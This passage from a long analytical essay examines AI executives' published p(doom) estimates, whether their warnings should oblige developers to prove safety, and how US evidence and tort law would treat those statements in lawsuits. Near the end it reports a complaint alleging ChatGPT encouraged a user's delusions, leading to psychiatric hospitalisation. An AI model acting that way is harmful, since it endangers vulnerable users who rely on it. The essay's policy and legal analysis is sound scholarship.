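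The 20% is a conditional forecast and the 11% an unconditional one, and both describe the same beliefs. The unconditional figure can rise even if the forecaster thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before. It would go from 11% to 20% if the forecaster became certain that superintelligence would arrive by the date. This could explain some of the rise in insiders' estimates during 2026. Christiano's figure for the coming year went from 4% to nearly 10% between September and November, and an earlier expected date for superintelligence would be enough to produce a jump like that.

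Christiano's statement, quoted by Axios, contains a conditional and an unconditional forecast that readers can easily confuse. He wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects people to lose control of it for good. "I expect" suggests a probability well above 50%. His unconditional estimate was 15% over three years. The two are consistent if he thinks that superintelligence may take longer than three years, or that alignment may improve before it comes. A headline saying he is nearly certain that people will lose control would exaggerate his view, and the 15% is not his estimate of the risk if a developer goes ahead with today's methods.

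For an argument about the burden of proof, the conditional figure is usually the one that matters. A regulator deciding whether to let a developer build superintelligence can't rely on the possibility that nobody will build it, because granting permission makes it more likely that somebody does. Two forecasters might both arrive at 10%, one because superintelligence is certain to come and is 10% likely to be fatal, the other because it is 20% likely to come and 50% likely to be fatal. By the second forecaster's estimate, the regulator would be permitting something five times as dangerous. Hubinger hasn't said how likely he thinks superintelligence is within the decade. If nearly all of his figure depends on it, his conditional estimate is at least 12.5% if he thinks superintelligence is 80% likely, and at least 20% if he thinks it is 50% likely.

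### Forecasts that assume a rescue

A forecast can also factor in the chance of regulation, which makes it a poor guide to whether regulation is needed. A forecaster might believe that the risk is 20% without regulation and 5% with it, and be 80% sure that governments will regulate. The overall estimate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If legislators reject regulation because 8% seems too low to justify it, the same forecaster would put the risk at 20%.

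Axios reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called himself optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent catastrophe. His optimism is therefore partly a prediction about how other people will act. It gives governments no reason to relax, because relaxing would weaken the response he is counting on. If his argument is right, he can be optimistic and still agree with pessimists about how dangerous the technology would be if everyone ignored the risk.

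Most of the other speakers leave this point open. When Hubinger and his colleagues went public, Axios wrote that AI's creators foresee possible catastrophe "absent a shift" in how countries review and release powerful models. That would make the estimates conditional on no new rules, but the condition is the journalists' description and doesn't appear in Hubinger's post. Turner gave his estimate of one in three while urging companies to slow their largest training runs. If he assumed they wouldn't, a slowdown could lower the risk. If he had already allowed for some chance of a slowdown, the risk without one must be higher than one in three.

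### When 10% means "I don't know"

According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. By contrast, an insurer who puts the chance of a claim at 10% has records of thousands of similar customers, about a tenth of whom made claims. No comparable records exist for superintelligence. A researcher who gives 10% may mean something more like "I don't expect this, I can't rule it out, and it would be silly to call it one in a million", and might have trouble explaining why the answer wasn't 5% or 25%.

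Hinton told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," a remark that Axios quotes beside his own estimate of 10 to 20%. The estimates also look like guesses. They cluster on round numbers, and Amodei's range was the same in June 2026 as it had been a year earlier, although AI had changed enormously in between. Estimates from people outside the companies vary much more, up to the 99.99% given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. On this evidence, small differences between the figures shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

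Not knowing the size of a risk is a poor reason for confidence. For a single decision that people have to make now, a 10% estimate that comes from ignorance should count as much as one that comes from good records. New evidence could change the first estimate a lot, so it is worth investigating further before taking the risk. A developer who explains that "10%" only meant "we have no idea" has still admitted to being unable to show that the risk is small.

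The shorthand does weaken the comparison with a dangerous aeroplane, which both Chang and Axios used. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing suggests a known defect that brings down one flight in ten. An untested aircraft of a new kind would be a closer match. Its engineers might give the same 10% because they can't predict how it will behave. Most people would refuse to board either plane, but test flights could show that the new one was quite safe all along, or that it can't fly at all.

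### What the numbers can still do

Averaging the figures makes no sense. The mean of Amodei's 25%, Musk's 20%, the middle of Hinton's range, Hubinger's 10% and Turner's one in three is about 21%, but this is not the probability of any event. It combines estimates of extinction with estimates of things going really badly, estimates over ten years with estimates that give no date, and an upper bound with a lower bound.

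The percentages also can't be used to rank the speakers from calm to frightened. Hubinger's and Turner's estimates are the most comparable, since both spoke of AI killing humanity within ten years. But Hubinger's "over 10%" doesn't exclude Turner's one in three, and Turner may have been allowing for a slowdown that Hubinger left out, so there is no basis for claiming that Turner is three times as worried.

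One person's figure can still be compared with a stated level of tolerable risk, because this only requires knowing whether the figure is above the limit, and often the answer is the same on every reasonable reading. On the reading of Amodei's 25% most favorable to developers, only a tenth of it refers to extinction, and he meant it to cover a whole century. That leaves a risk of 2.5% in 100 years, or about 1 in 4,000 a year. Divided equally among ten developers, it is about 1 in 40,000 a year for each. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 as an illustration for loss of control. If that limit is yearly, each developer's share is still two and a half times as high.

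The result depends on the limit. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year, this generous reading of Amodei's estimate would pass easily, while Hubinger's 1% a year would narrowly fail, even after the same division among ten developers. Pichai and LeCun gave no number, so the test can't be applied to them.

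## Three ways a warning can count against its author

Even when a developer's own estimate is far above any plausible limit on risk, it may be unclear why anyone should hold the developer to it, since the estimate could be wrong or the company might not believe it. Advocates of the rule that developers must show safety first have three answers, which they usually give together. The first treats the warning as evidence. The people who know most say the risk is high, so it probably is. The second treats it as a concession, because a company can't announce a danger and then dismiss it as imaginary. The third treats it as notice, because someone who foresees a danger and proceeds anyway owes more care than someone who didn't foresee it. These arguments have different premises, so an objection can defeat one without affecting the others.

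### The warning as evidence

1. People with inside knowledge of frontier AI say that it carries a high risk of catastrophe.
2. They are sincere, and they are competent to judge this risk.
3. So the risk is probably high.
4. Anyone who wants to expose other people to a high risk of catastrophe should first show that it is acceptably small.
5. So frontier developers should show that their technology is safe before they go on.

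The argument depends mostly on premise 2. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement when she is both sincere and competent on the point. Being competent means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true. Fricker thinks a listener should always make some assessment of both sincerity and competence before believing a speaker.

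Because the definition covers one statement at a time, a person can be trustworthy about one thing and not about another. Hubinger is well placed to know that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but that doesn't mean he can estimate the chance of human extinction within ten years. Gold (2026) makes this objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complaining that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one.

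If Gold is right, step 3 loses its support, but he hasn't shown that the risk is low. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a statement is false from a circumstance that merely cancels the listener's right to assume it is true. Gold's point is of the second kind. Someone who accepts it should ignore Hubinger's percentage and go back to whatever they thought before he posted it. Insincerity has the same effect, since a danger that an executive exaggerates for investors could still be real.

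In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He would trust that figure to some extent, much as people trust economists' long-term predictions. He thinks such estimates aren't enough to drive policy alone, but are an important signal because experts' intuitions draw on knowledge of their field. On this view, premise 2 is partly true, and step 3 should probably read "the risk could well be high".

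Advocates can also argue for caution without relying on anybody's word, including that of AI companies, as the philosopher Richard Chappell does in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026). He argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that we should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

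One sceptic in the comments thought that today's language models were not leading towards superintelligence, and that the beliefs of serious people were no evidence that they were. Another participant replied that anyone can misjudge an argument, so it makes sense to move some way towards credible people who disagree. He counted the AI companies among them, although he expected them to lie to some degree in their own interests. It seems reasonable to let insiders' warnings shift an estimate that rests mainly on other grounds.

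If the evidence argument works, its conclusion applies to every frontier developer, including those that never warned anyone. It would work equally well if the same warnings came from university researchers with the same access to the models, so it isn't really directed against the people who gave the warning.

### The warning as a concession

1. The developer has said that its technology carries a high risk of catastrophe.
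2. Someone who has asserted something can't reject a proposal on the ground that it is false, unless they first take it back.
3. So the developer can't reject the rule "show safety first" on the ground that the risk is imaginary, unless it takes back its warning.

Neither premise requires the warning to be sincere or true, so even an advocate who thought AI was harmless could use this argument. Newport, a computer scientist, comes close to this in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. But he still judges Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks by their own statements, and objects that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction.

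This argument depends mostly on premise 1, so the speaker's exact words matter. Newport adds that the Anthropic employees "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither of the posts he quotes says this. A company can fairly refuse to answer for a concession that a critic has invented. It can also point out that an employee's personal opinion commits only the employee, though courts have their own rules about that.

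A developer can keep a warning from counting against it by retracting the warning. This is reasonable if the developer has learned something new, but a company that does it in the week a bill comes up for a vote should expect questions about what it learned.

The conclusion is also limited, because it answers only one objection to the rule. It does not answer Amodei's objection to a pause, which is that authoritarian states would build the technology first. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes researchers who think along related lines. They expect the first lab with self-improving AI to pull far ahead and be able to stop everyone else. A researcher who thinks that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that he could build a safe one, may therefore feel obliged to build it first. He can believe this without contradicting his own warning.

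The advocate can make a stronger case only if the developer has conceded more than the danger. In November 2026, OpenAI also accepted that further progress should depend on demonstrated safeguards, so an advocate can now use both the danger and that principle to argue against OpenAI.

### Is this only a personal attack?

An executive might object that this is only an accusation of inconsistency and doesn't address whether the rule is good. Logic textbooks generally classify personal attacks, including the reply "you do it too", as the *ad hominem* fallacy.

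The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, points out that arguing *ad hominem* originally meant reasoning from what an opponent had already granted, which was a respectable way to argue. John Locke's description of it was "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The opponent could accept the conclusion, retract the concession or challenge the inference, and his character was irrelevant. The argument against the executive takes the same form.

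He is partly right, though, because an argument from his concessions proves nothing to people who never made them. A senator who has never thought AI dangerous has no reason to be moved by what Amodei conceded. Hitchcock credits Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician, with identifying the mistake of presenting such an argument as if it settled the matter for everybody. Advocates can easily make this mistake about AI by going from "the companies admit it themselves" to "so the danger is real". They start by setting aside whether the companies are sincere or competent, but their conclusion depends on the companies being both.

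People who ask a developer "If you believe that, why are you building it?" are appealing to its conduct as well as its words. Hitchcock discusses an old example from Whately, in which critics call a sportsman barbarous for killing hares for amusement, and the sportsman asks why they eat meat. The critics then owe an explanation of how killing for food differs from killing for sport, though his question doesn't prove that hunting is innocent. A developer likewise owes an explanation of how it can believe its own warning and continue building, and it usually cites the race with other builders. The apparent inconsistency is at most a reason to doubt that the developer means what it says, and doesn't show that the warning is false.

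### The warning as notice

1. The developer believes that its work carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. It goes on with the work.
3. Someone who believes that an activity endangers other people, and goes on with it, owes them more care than someone who is unaware of the danger.
4. In this case, more care includes showing that the risk is acceptably small before going on.
5. So the developer should show that its technology is safe before it goes on.

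Here a public warning is only a sign that premise 1 is true.

Premise 3 has a parallel in criminal law. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) lists the usual mental states from most to least blameworthy. A person who believes there is a substantial risk of causing harm is reckless, while one who should be aware of the risk but isn't is negligent, which is less blameworthy. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, draws a similar contrast about inventors. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, deluded himself into thinking that something dangerous was safe, whereas many AI executives acknowledge the danger and carry on.

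But recklessness involves a risk that is unjustifiable as well as substantial, according to *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter by the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan. A surgeon who knows that one patient in ten will die isn't reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance. A developer can use the race as a similar justification, arguing that others would build the technology less carefully, so its own work lowers the overall risk. That would be a serious answer if it were true, which is one of the things advocates want the developer to show.

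For Alexander and Ferzan, what matters is the risk a person believed he was taking, even if he was mistaken. Dorf on Law's *How Important Is Reality?* (2012) gives the example of a father who is convinced that an unripe tomato will almost certainly kill his son, but gives it to him because the boy has been pleading for it. The actual risk is negligible. With complete information, every harm would be either certain or impossible, so a risk exists only relative to what somebody knows. Alexander and Ferzan think the beliefs of the person acting are the only non-arbitrary basis for judging the risk.

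Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, finds this too harsh and argues that the belief may be false but must be reasonable. In one example, adapted from an English case, a lodger named Parker sets fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house, believing that the neighbours may be at home. They are out, so the fire never threatens them, but Stark would still call Parker reckless because anyone in his position would have seen the danger. A harder case is a professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, wrongly believing that violence in Ramallah could reach them there. Stark thinks that whether the professor is reckless depends partly on how much people can be expected to know about the region's geography.

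The fear of AI catastrophe probably passes Stark's test, which excludes only beliefs that nobody with ordinary intelligence and basic knowledge of the world would form. Newport might disagree, since he suspects an ideology of technological salvation drives the companies. If he is right, the companies' leaders may be more like the father with the tomato than like Parker, and their belief would be a weaker basis for calling them reckless. Newport has other grounds for complaint, because he expects badly supervised agents with hacking tools to do serious harm in any case.

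But Stark is writing about criminal punishment, and a duty to check is a much lighter burden. The father should find out whether unripe tomatoes are poisonous before serving one. His belief is reason enough to check, even though it is false and rather silly.

The father could check in a minute, but a frontier developer might need years and methods that don't exist yet, which makes premise 4 harder to defend than premise 3. A worried company could also take care, by hiring more safety researchers or delaying a model as Anthropic did for six weeks, without showing anyone that the remaining risk was small. To argue that the company owes others proof of safety, the advocate has to add that the people at risk can't inspect the models themselves or opt out of the danger.

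### Four invented companies

Suppose four companies train equally capable models that carry the same unknown risk. Candid warns the public and means it. Booster's leaders think the danger is negligible, but they publish the same warning only because investors like technology that sounds powerful. Quiet's leaders are as worried as Candid's but say nothing. Doubter's leaders have studied the case for expecting catastrophe, think it is wrong, and say so.

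| Company | Its words as evidence of danger | Concession | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Good evidence, if it is competent | Holds | Holds |
| Booster | None | Holds until it retracts | Fails |
| Quiet | None, unless its private views come out | Fails | Holds, but outsiders can't easily prove it |
| Doubter | Evidence against, if it is competent | Fails | Fails |

Candid and Booster say the same things, so outsiders may not be able to tell them apart. The concession argument works against both, which explains much of its appeal. Booster could escape the argument by admitting that it misled its investors, but it would probably rather accept the concession.

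Quiet's internal discussions, if leaked, might be better evidence than Candid's public warning, because nobody wrote them to impress an audience. Doubter's denial is also testimony, so a listener who trusts Candid because it is sincere and competent has to judge Doubter by the same standard. If the two are equally well informed, the denial offsets at least part of the warning. Doubter might still be negligent if it should have seen the danger.

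Concession and notice are a poor basis for a law covering the whole industry. Together they apply to Candid, Booster and Quiet but not to Doubter, whose models are just as dangerous and whose precautions are probably the weakest. The evidence argument applies to all four, because if Candid's warning shows that models of this type are dangerous, Doubter's models are dangerous too. It is therefore the only one of the three arguments from the warnings that could justify a general rule, and it requires both sincerity and competence. A direct argument like Chappell's would also apply to all four.

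### The airline comparison

Versions of the same comparison appeared throughout these debates, and they don't all support the same argument. *Video Link*, a forum post, reproduces a television interview in which the technology critic Aza Raskin imagines boarding a plane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. The interviewer, Lester Holt, replied, "Leave me at the gate!" As the imagined passenger, Holt treats the engineers' opinion as evidence that the plane is unsafe.

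In June 2025, Axios asked whether readers would board a plane at the odds of catastrophe that AI developers give, then added, "Would you build a plane and let others on at those odds?" The second question is about notice, because it concerns what builders owe passengers when they believe the plane is dangerous.

In September 2026, Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. After that, Boeing could hardly tell a regulator that the danger was imaginary. Because the warning is about future aircraft, this version also fits Hubinger's view that present models carry little risk. A passenger could reasonably stay on today's flight and still want Boeing to stop work on the next plane. The comparison was still circulating on 30 November,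 when BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used it as a headline, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*

The Boeing comparison fits AI in that outsiders depend on a builder who knows far more than they do, and nobody would accept the builder's ignorance as a reason to take off. Most people feel that the plane should stay on the ground until Boeing has shown that it is safe. But aviation rules already require that, whatever Boeing's staff say about the plane. The comparison therefore supports regulating AI like aviation more than it supports basing the duty to prove safety on a developer's admission of risk.

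Unlike AI developers, aircraft engineers have crash records, and their passengers choose to board. Holt could refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of the risk when a developer trains a superintelligence, and a catastrophe would kill people who had never used AI. This counts against the developers, since consent is a large part of what makes it acceptable for test pilots and mountaineers to run high risks. A surgeon who tells a patient about a one-in-ten risk of death has met part of her duty, because the patient can refuse the operation. The public can't refuse when an AI company tells them about the same risk, so the company can't claim the same credit for being open.

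The comparison is also unfair to developers in one respect. When one airline grounds a dangerous plane, its passengers aren't forced onto a worse one. If one AI developer stops, the others may continue, and everyone is exposed to whatever the less careful companies build. Goedecke adds that many AI researchers think humanity can survive in the long term only with superintelligent help, which would make AI development more like an evacuation flight. People board risky evacuation flights, but they would want good evidence that staying behind was more dangerous. The fear of less careful rivals is a reason to stop all developers rather than let one proceed unchecked.

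## Admissions in the law of evidence and in liability cases

People who say that AI companies have "admitted" the danger often combine two legal ideas. One is that an opponent may use a company's own words against it in court. The other is that people rarely make statements that damage themselves unless they are true. American evidence law has a separate rule for each idea, with different conditions, and an AI executive's warning fits the first much better than the second.

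Both rules deal with hearsay, a statement from outside the trial that somebody offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave the usual reasons. The speaker might have lied, misperceived or misremembered, or the listener might have taken the words out of context. Also, nobody cross-examined the speaker at the time.

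### Two rules that commentators merge

Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a plaintiff use some out-of-court statements against an opposing party. The current text, published by U.S. Congress, lists five kinds:

- the party's own statement
- a statement the party adopted as true
- a statement by someone the party authorised to speak on the subject
- a statement by an employee or agent on a matter within the scope of the job, made while the job lasted
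- a statement by a co-conspirator that furthered the conspiracy

These statements need not have been damaging when the speaker made them. They were called "admissions" in the rule's heading until the drafters dropped the word in 2011. In their note, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rule 801*, the drafters explain that a statement can qualify even if it "admitted" nothing, and that the old name could cause confusion with Rule 804(b)(3).

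The statements don't have to be reliable to be admitted, either. According to the original drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 801* (2010), courts admit them because of how the adversary system works, and "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required". A company can't reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. So the warning that Booster, the invented company, published only to impress investors would be admissible against it, just as the sincere company's warning would be.

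Rule 804(b)(3), on statements against interest, does depend on reliability. The statement must have been so contrary to the speaker's financial interest, or so likely to expose the speaker to liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable, for example because of death, serious illness or a refusal to testify. Altman and Amodei can testify, so a plaintiff would seldom need this rule for them. A plaintiff who did need it would have to show that the warning was against the speaker's interest when he gave it, which is hard if the warning also advertised how powerful his product was.

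In *Williamson*, the Supreme Court narrowed the rule further, holding that it covers only the individual remarks that are self-damaging. Police had stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot of a rental car. He told a federal agent that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson, then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. Harris damaged himself by saying he knew about the cocaine, but naming Williamson may well have helped him, since minor figures in a drug conspiracy often get shorter sentences. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice O'Connor wrote. The Court sent the case back so that a lower court could examine the confession remark by remark.

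Readers can apply the same method to AI executives' statements outside court. Hubinger damaged his employer when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His view that the company was doing what it could was not damaging, so the admission does not make that view more credible.

### A remark on a podcast

A plaintiff who sues OpenAI in federal court might want to use Altman's August 2026 podcast interview, in which he worried that people might lose control of very capable systems. The plaintiff first has to connect Altman's words to a party in the case. If Altman is himself a defendant, his words can be admitted against him whether he spoke as chief executive or as a private person. If OpenAI is the only defendant, the plaintiff has to show that OpenAI authorised Altman to speak on the subject or that the subject fell within the scope of his job.

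The second route now requires only that the statement concerned the employee's area of work. Courts used to ask whether making the statement was itself part of the employee's job, and they usually excluded it because, as the drafters observed, "few principals employ agents for the purpose of making damaging statements". Under the current rule, Hubinger's posts about alignment would probably be admissible against Anthropic, which employed him to work on alignment. Adding "these are my own views" would help show that the company hadn't authorised the posts, but alignment would still be part of his job.

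Another difficulty for the plaintiff is that the remark is a forecast. Ordinary witnesses may not speculate and must have first-hand knowledge of what they describe. The drafters noted that a party's own statements have long been exempt from both restrictions, so a jury could hear a percentage that its author would struggle to justify. The company could ask the judge to exclude the number as more inflammatory than informative, or insist that the jury hear the rest of the passage. For Amodei's 25%, for instance, the rest would include his 75% chance of a very good outcome.

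The table applies these steps to some real statements, assuming a plaintiff in federal court offers each one to prove that the danger exists.

| Statement | Defendant | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's warnings of early and mid-2015 | OpenAI | Stays out, because OpenAI did not exist yet |
| The same warnings | Altman himself | Comes in as his own words |
| Musk's 2014 remark that AI was "summoning the demon" | SpaceX's AI companies | Doubtful, because AI was not part of his job at a rocket company |
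| Amodei's 25%, September 2025 | Anthropic | Comes in |
| Hubinger's posts, September 2026 | Anthropic | Comes in |
| Coxon's posts, September 2026 | Anthropic | Mostly stays out, because he had resigned |
| Christiano's podcast estimate, November 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear, because a single board member may not count as the company's agent |
| Any statement by Anthropic's staff | Meta | Stays out, because Meta did not make it |

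One company's statement is not an admission by its competitor (last row), which undercuts the claim that "the industry" has admitted the danger. Plaintiffs in asbestos cases did, however, find ways to prove what a whole industry knew. A 2024 amendment also made a limited exception for a defendant whose liability derives directly from someone else's. If SpaceX inherited liability from xAI, for instance, statements that could be used against xAI could also be used against SpaceX.

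Coxon's posts may still be admissible. Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, and a statement that a party has adopted counts as the party's own. Anthropic would reply that Amodei never said which parts he agreed with, and a judge might well accept that argument.

The posts could also help to show that Anthropic's leaders had notice of Coxon's concern by 9 September, which is much easier than using them to prove that AI might kill everyone. Hearsay covers only statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. If an engineer emails the chief executive to say that a model is unsafe, for example, a plaintiff can use the email to show that the chief executive received a warning, even if the engineer was wrong about the model.

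State courts have their own rules. California's rule, as the federal drafters pointed out, covers statements that a party authorised someone to make "for" it. The state has no equally broad provision for employees' statements. A chief executive will usually have that authority, but a researcher posting on X probably won't. A jury might therefore hear Hubinger's percentage in a federal court in San Francisco but not in a state court there.

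### What an admission leaves to be proved

Lawyers call a statement admitted into evidence under Rule 801(d)(2) an evidentiary admission. The company can explain it, contradict it or call witnesses who disagree with it. A judicial admission is a formal concession made in the lawsuit, usually in a written pleading or an agreement between the parties, and it is conclusive.

A federal appeals court applied this rule strictly in *Soo Line Railroad Company v. St. Louis Southwestern Railway Company* (1997). The Soo sued another railway to recover about $600,000 in old charges. A three-year time limit would bar the claim if the Soo was seeking payment for services it had provided, so on appeal it argued that it had only received services. But its complaint had asked for compensation for "services its agents performed". The court held the Soo to those words without deciding whether its argument was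 right. The judges conceded that the rule "smacks of legalism", but thought a party shouldn't be able to dispute what it had already told a court in the most formal way available.

Even a signed legal document may not be conclusive in a different lawsuit. *Armstead v. National Freight, Inc* (2019), decided by the Appellate Court of Illinois, concerned a lorry driver who had settled a claim against his employer in Pennsylvania after a crash. The settlement described Clifton Armstead's only injury as a strained right knee. When he sued the other driver's company in Illinois for injuries to his back and shoulder as well, the trial judge treated the settlement as conclusive. The appeal court reversed, because a statement from another proceeding is only evidence and Armstead was entitled to explain it. The court added that a judicial admission must be unequivocal and concern concrete facts within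 the party's own knowledge, not inferences.

A podcast remark is much less formal than Armstead's settlement, and a probability of extinction is an inference. AI companies answering a complaint that quotes their leaders may well admit that the leaders made those statements. That admission would establish what Amodei said in September 2025, but not whether he was right.

Neither kind of admission shifts the burden of persuasion. An evidentiary admission can help a plaintiff produce enough evidence to reach a jury, which gives the company a strong practical reason to respond. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff still loses. A judicial admission settles one issue, but the plaintiff must still prove the others.

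A recent change to the federal rules makes earlier warnings somewhat more useful against people who later contradict them. Previously, an unsworn statement that conflicted with a witness's testimony could usually be used only to challenge the witness's credibility. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sent Congress an amendment that removes the oath requirement, effective 1 December. Under the amendment, lawyers can offer such statements as evidence of the facts themselves, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains. If Coxon testified that the danger was small, his posts could be used as evidence that it was large, even though he had left Anthropic when he wrote them.

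### What raises the standard or moves the burden

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The defendant's knowledge is relevant because a reasonable person who knows about a danger takes more precautions than one who doesn't.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. The paper argues on this basis that voluntary standards for managing AI risk may already carry legal weight, since a court can treat them as evidence of what is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues are computer scientists and philosophers, not lawyers, but the point about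 custom is standard law. An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals had no better safeguards. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer failed to take some reasonable precaution and that this failure caused the harm.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the usual modern test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

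The warnings from inside the companies support both sides of that argument. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger wrote, then building one may remain dangerous even with reasonable care, as the test requires. Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risk very small suggests that a careful developer could avoid the harm, and that negligence is therefore the right standard. Whether the activity is in common use depends on whether a court defines it as using AI, which more than a billion people do, or as training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. Courts have kept the category small, so Weil is asking them for a real extension.

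Even if the plaintiff succeeded, he would still have to prove an injury and its cause. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was, but doesn't require it to show in advance that its model is safe.

An executive's warning could matter most in a claim for punitive damages. In California a jury may award them if the plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant acted despicably and with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. To get them from a company, the plaintiff generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the conduct or approved it. A chief executive's warning can therefore establish awareness of the danger, the hardest part of the case, while an ordinary employee's is of limited use.

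But awareness of a risk isn't enough to prove conscious disregard. In a Ford Pinto case decided on appeal in 1981, there was evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and could have fixed it for a few dollars per car. A frontier developer could say that it knows of no such fix, spends heavily looking for one, and has warned everybody in the meantime. The plaintiff would have to argue that the available precaution was to stop, and that continuing without a solution was itself conscious disregard. A jury might agree, though it would also consider the developer's defence that less careful rivals would have continued anyway.

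Weil also wants to change the rules on punitive damages. He argues that nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking it. He proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add damages for the risk the company took, without requiring malice or recklessness.

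In a hypothetical case, an AI agent causes $100,000 of damage in an incident that had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If courts value each life at $10 million, the expected loss from that chance was $10 million. A court that awarded this amount as punitive damages could use the company's own published estimates as evidence of how large the chance was. But the award would be a hundred times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Using the estimates as evidence would also give companies a reason to stop publishing them.

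A few doctrines move the burden of proof to defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired in the direction of a third, who lost the sight of an eye and couldn't tell whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired that shot. The same court went further in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), holding that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer holds most of the relevant evidence.

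*Barker* is probably the closest American law comes to what the advocates want, but it puts the same burden on a manufacturer whether or not the company has ever expressed doubt about its design. The rule also applies only after someone has been injured.

European lawmakers have chosen similar triggers. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A separate directive on AI liability would have made causation easier to prove, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

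Kierans and colleagues draw on American nuclear law, which caps an operator's liability at the insurance available. They suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for federal certification of their safety practices. Developers would then have to document their safety in exchange for the cap, rather than because of anything their leaders had admitted.

### Lawsuits that cite the warnings

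Most lawsuits against AI companies concern injuries to individual users, and general warnings about extinction do little to help plaintiffs in those cases. *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Irwin, 2025) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Jacob Irwin's delusions about a theory of faster-than-light travel and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its product would cause depression and psychosis in some users. Altman's fear of losing control of superintelligence wouldn't prove that OpenAI knew this, because it concerns a different danger.

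Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also concerns harm to users, including children, and accuses Altman personally of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". It relies on the company's reassurances, such as its statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's promise of a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket. The state alleges that OpenAI hid what it knew. James Uthmeier, the attorney general, said that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). He has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026), a legal article on chatbot liability.

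A private plaintiff in Hawaii came closer to the argument about the burden of proof. In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (*Scientific American*), he says he asked a federal court for a temporary order barring the company's products from the state until it could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. He quotes Altman's June 2015 remark that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and concedes that Altman was probably joking. A plaintiff seeking such an order normally has to show that he is likely to win and that he faces irreparable harm, so OpenAI would not have had to demonstrate anything until he had met that burden.

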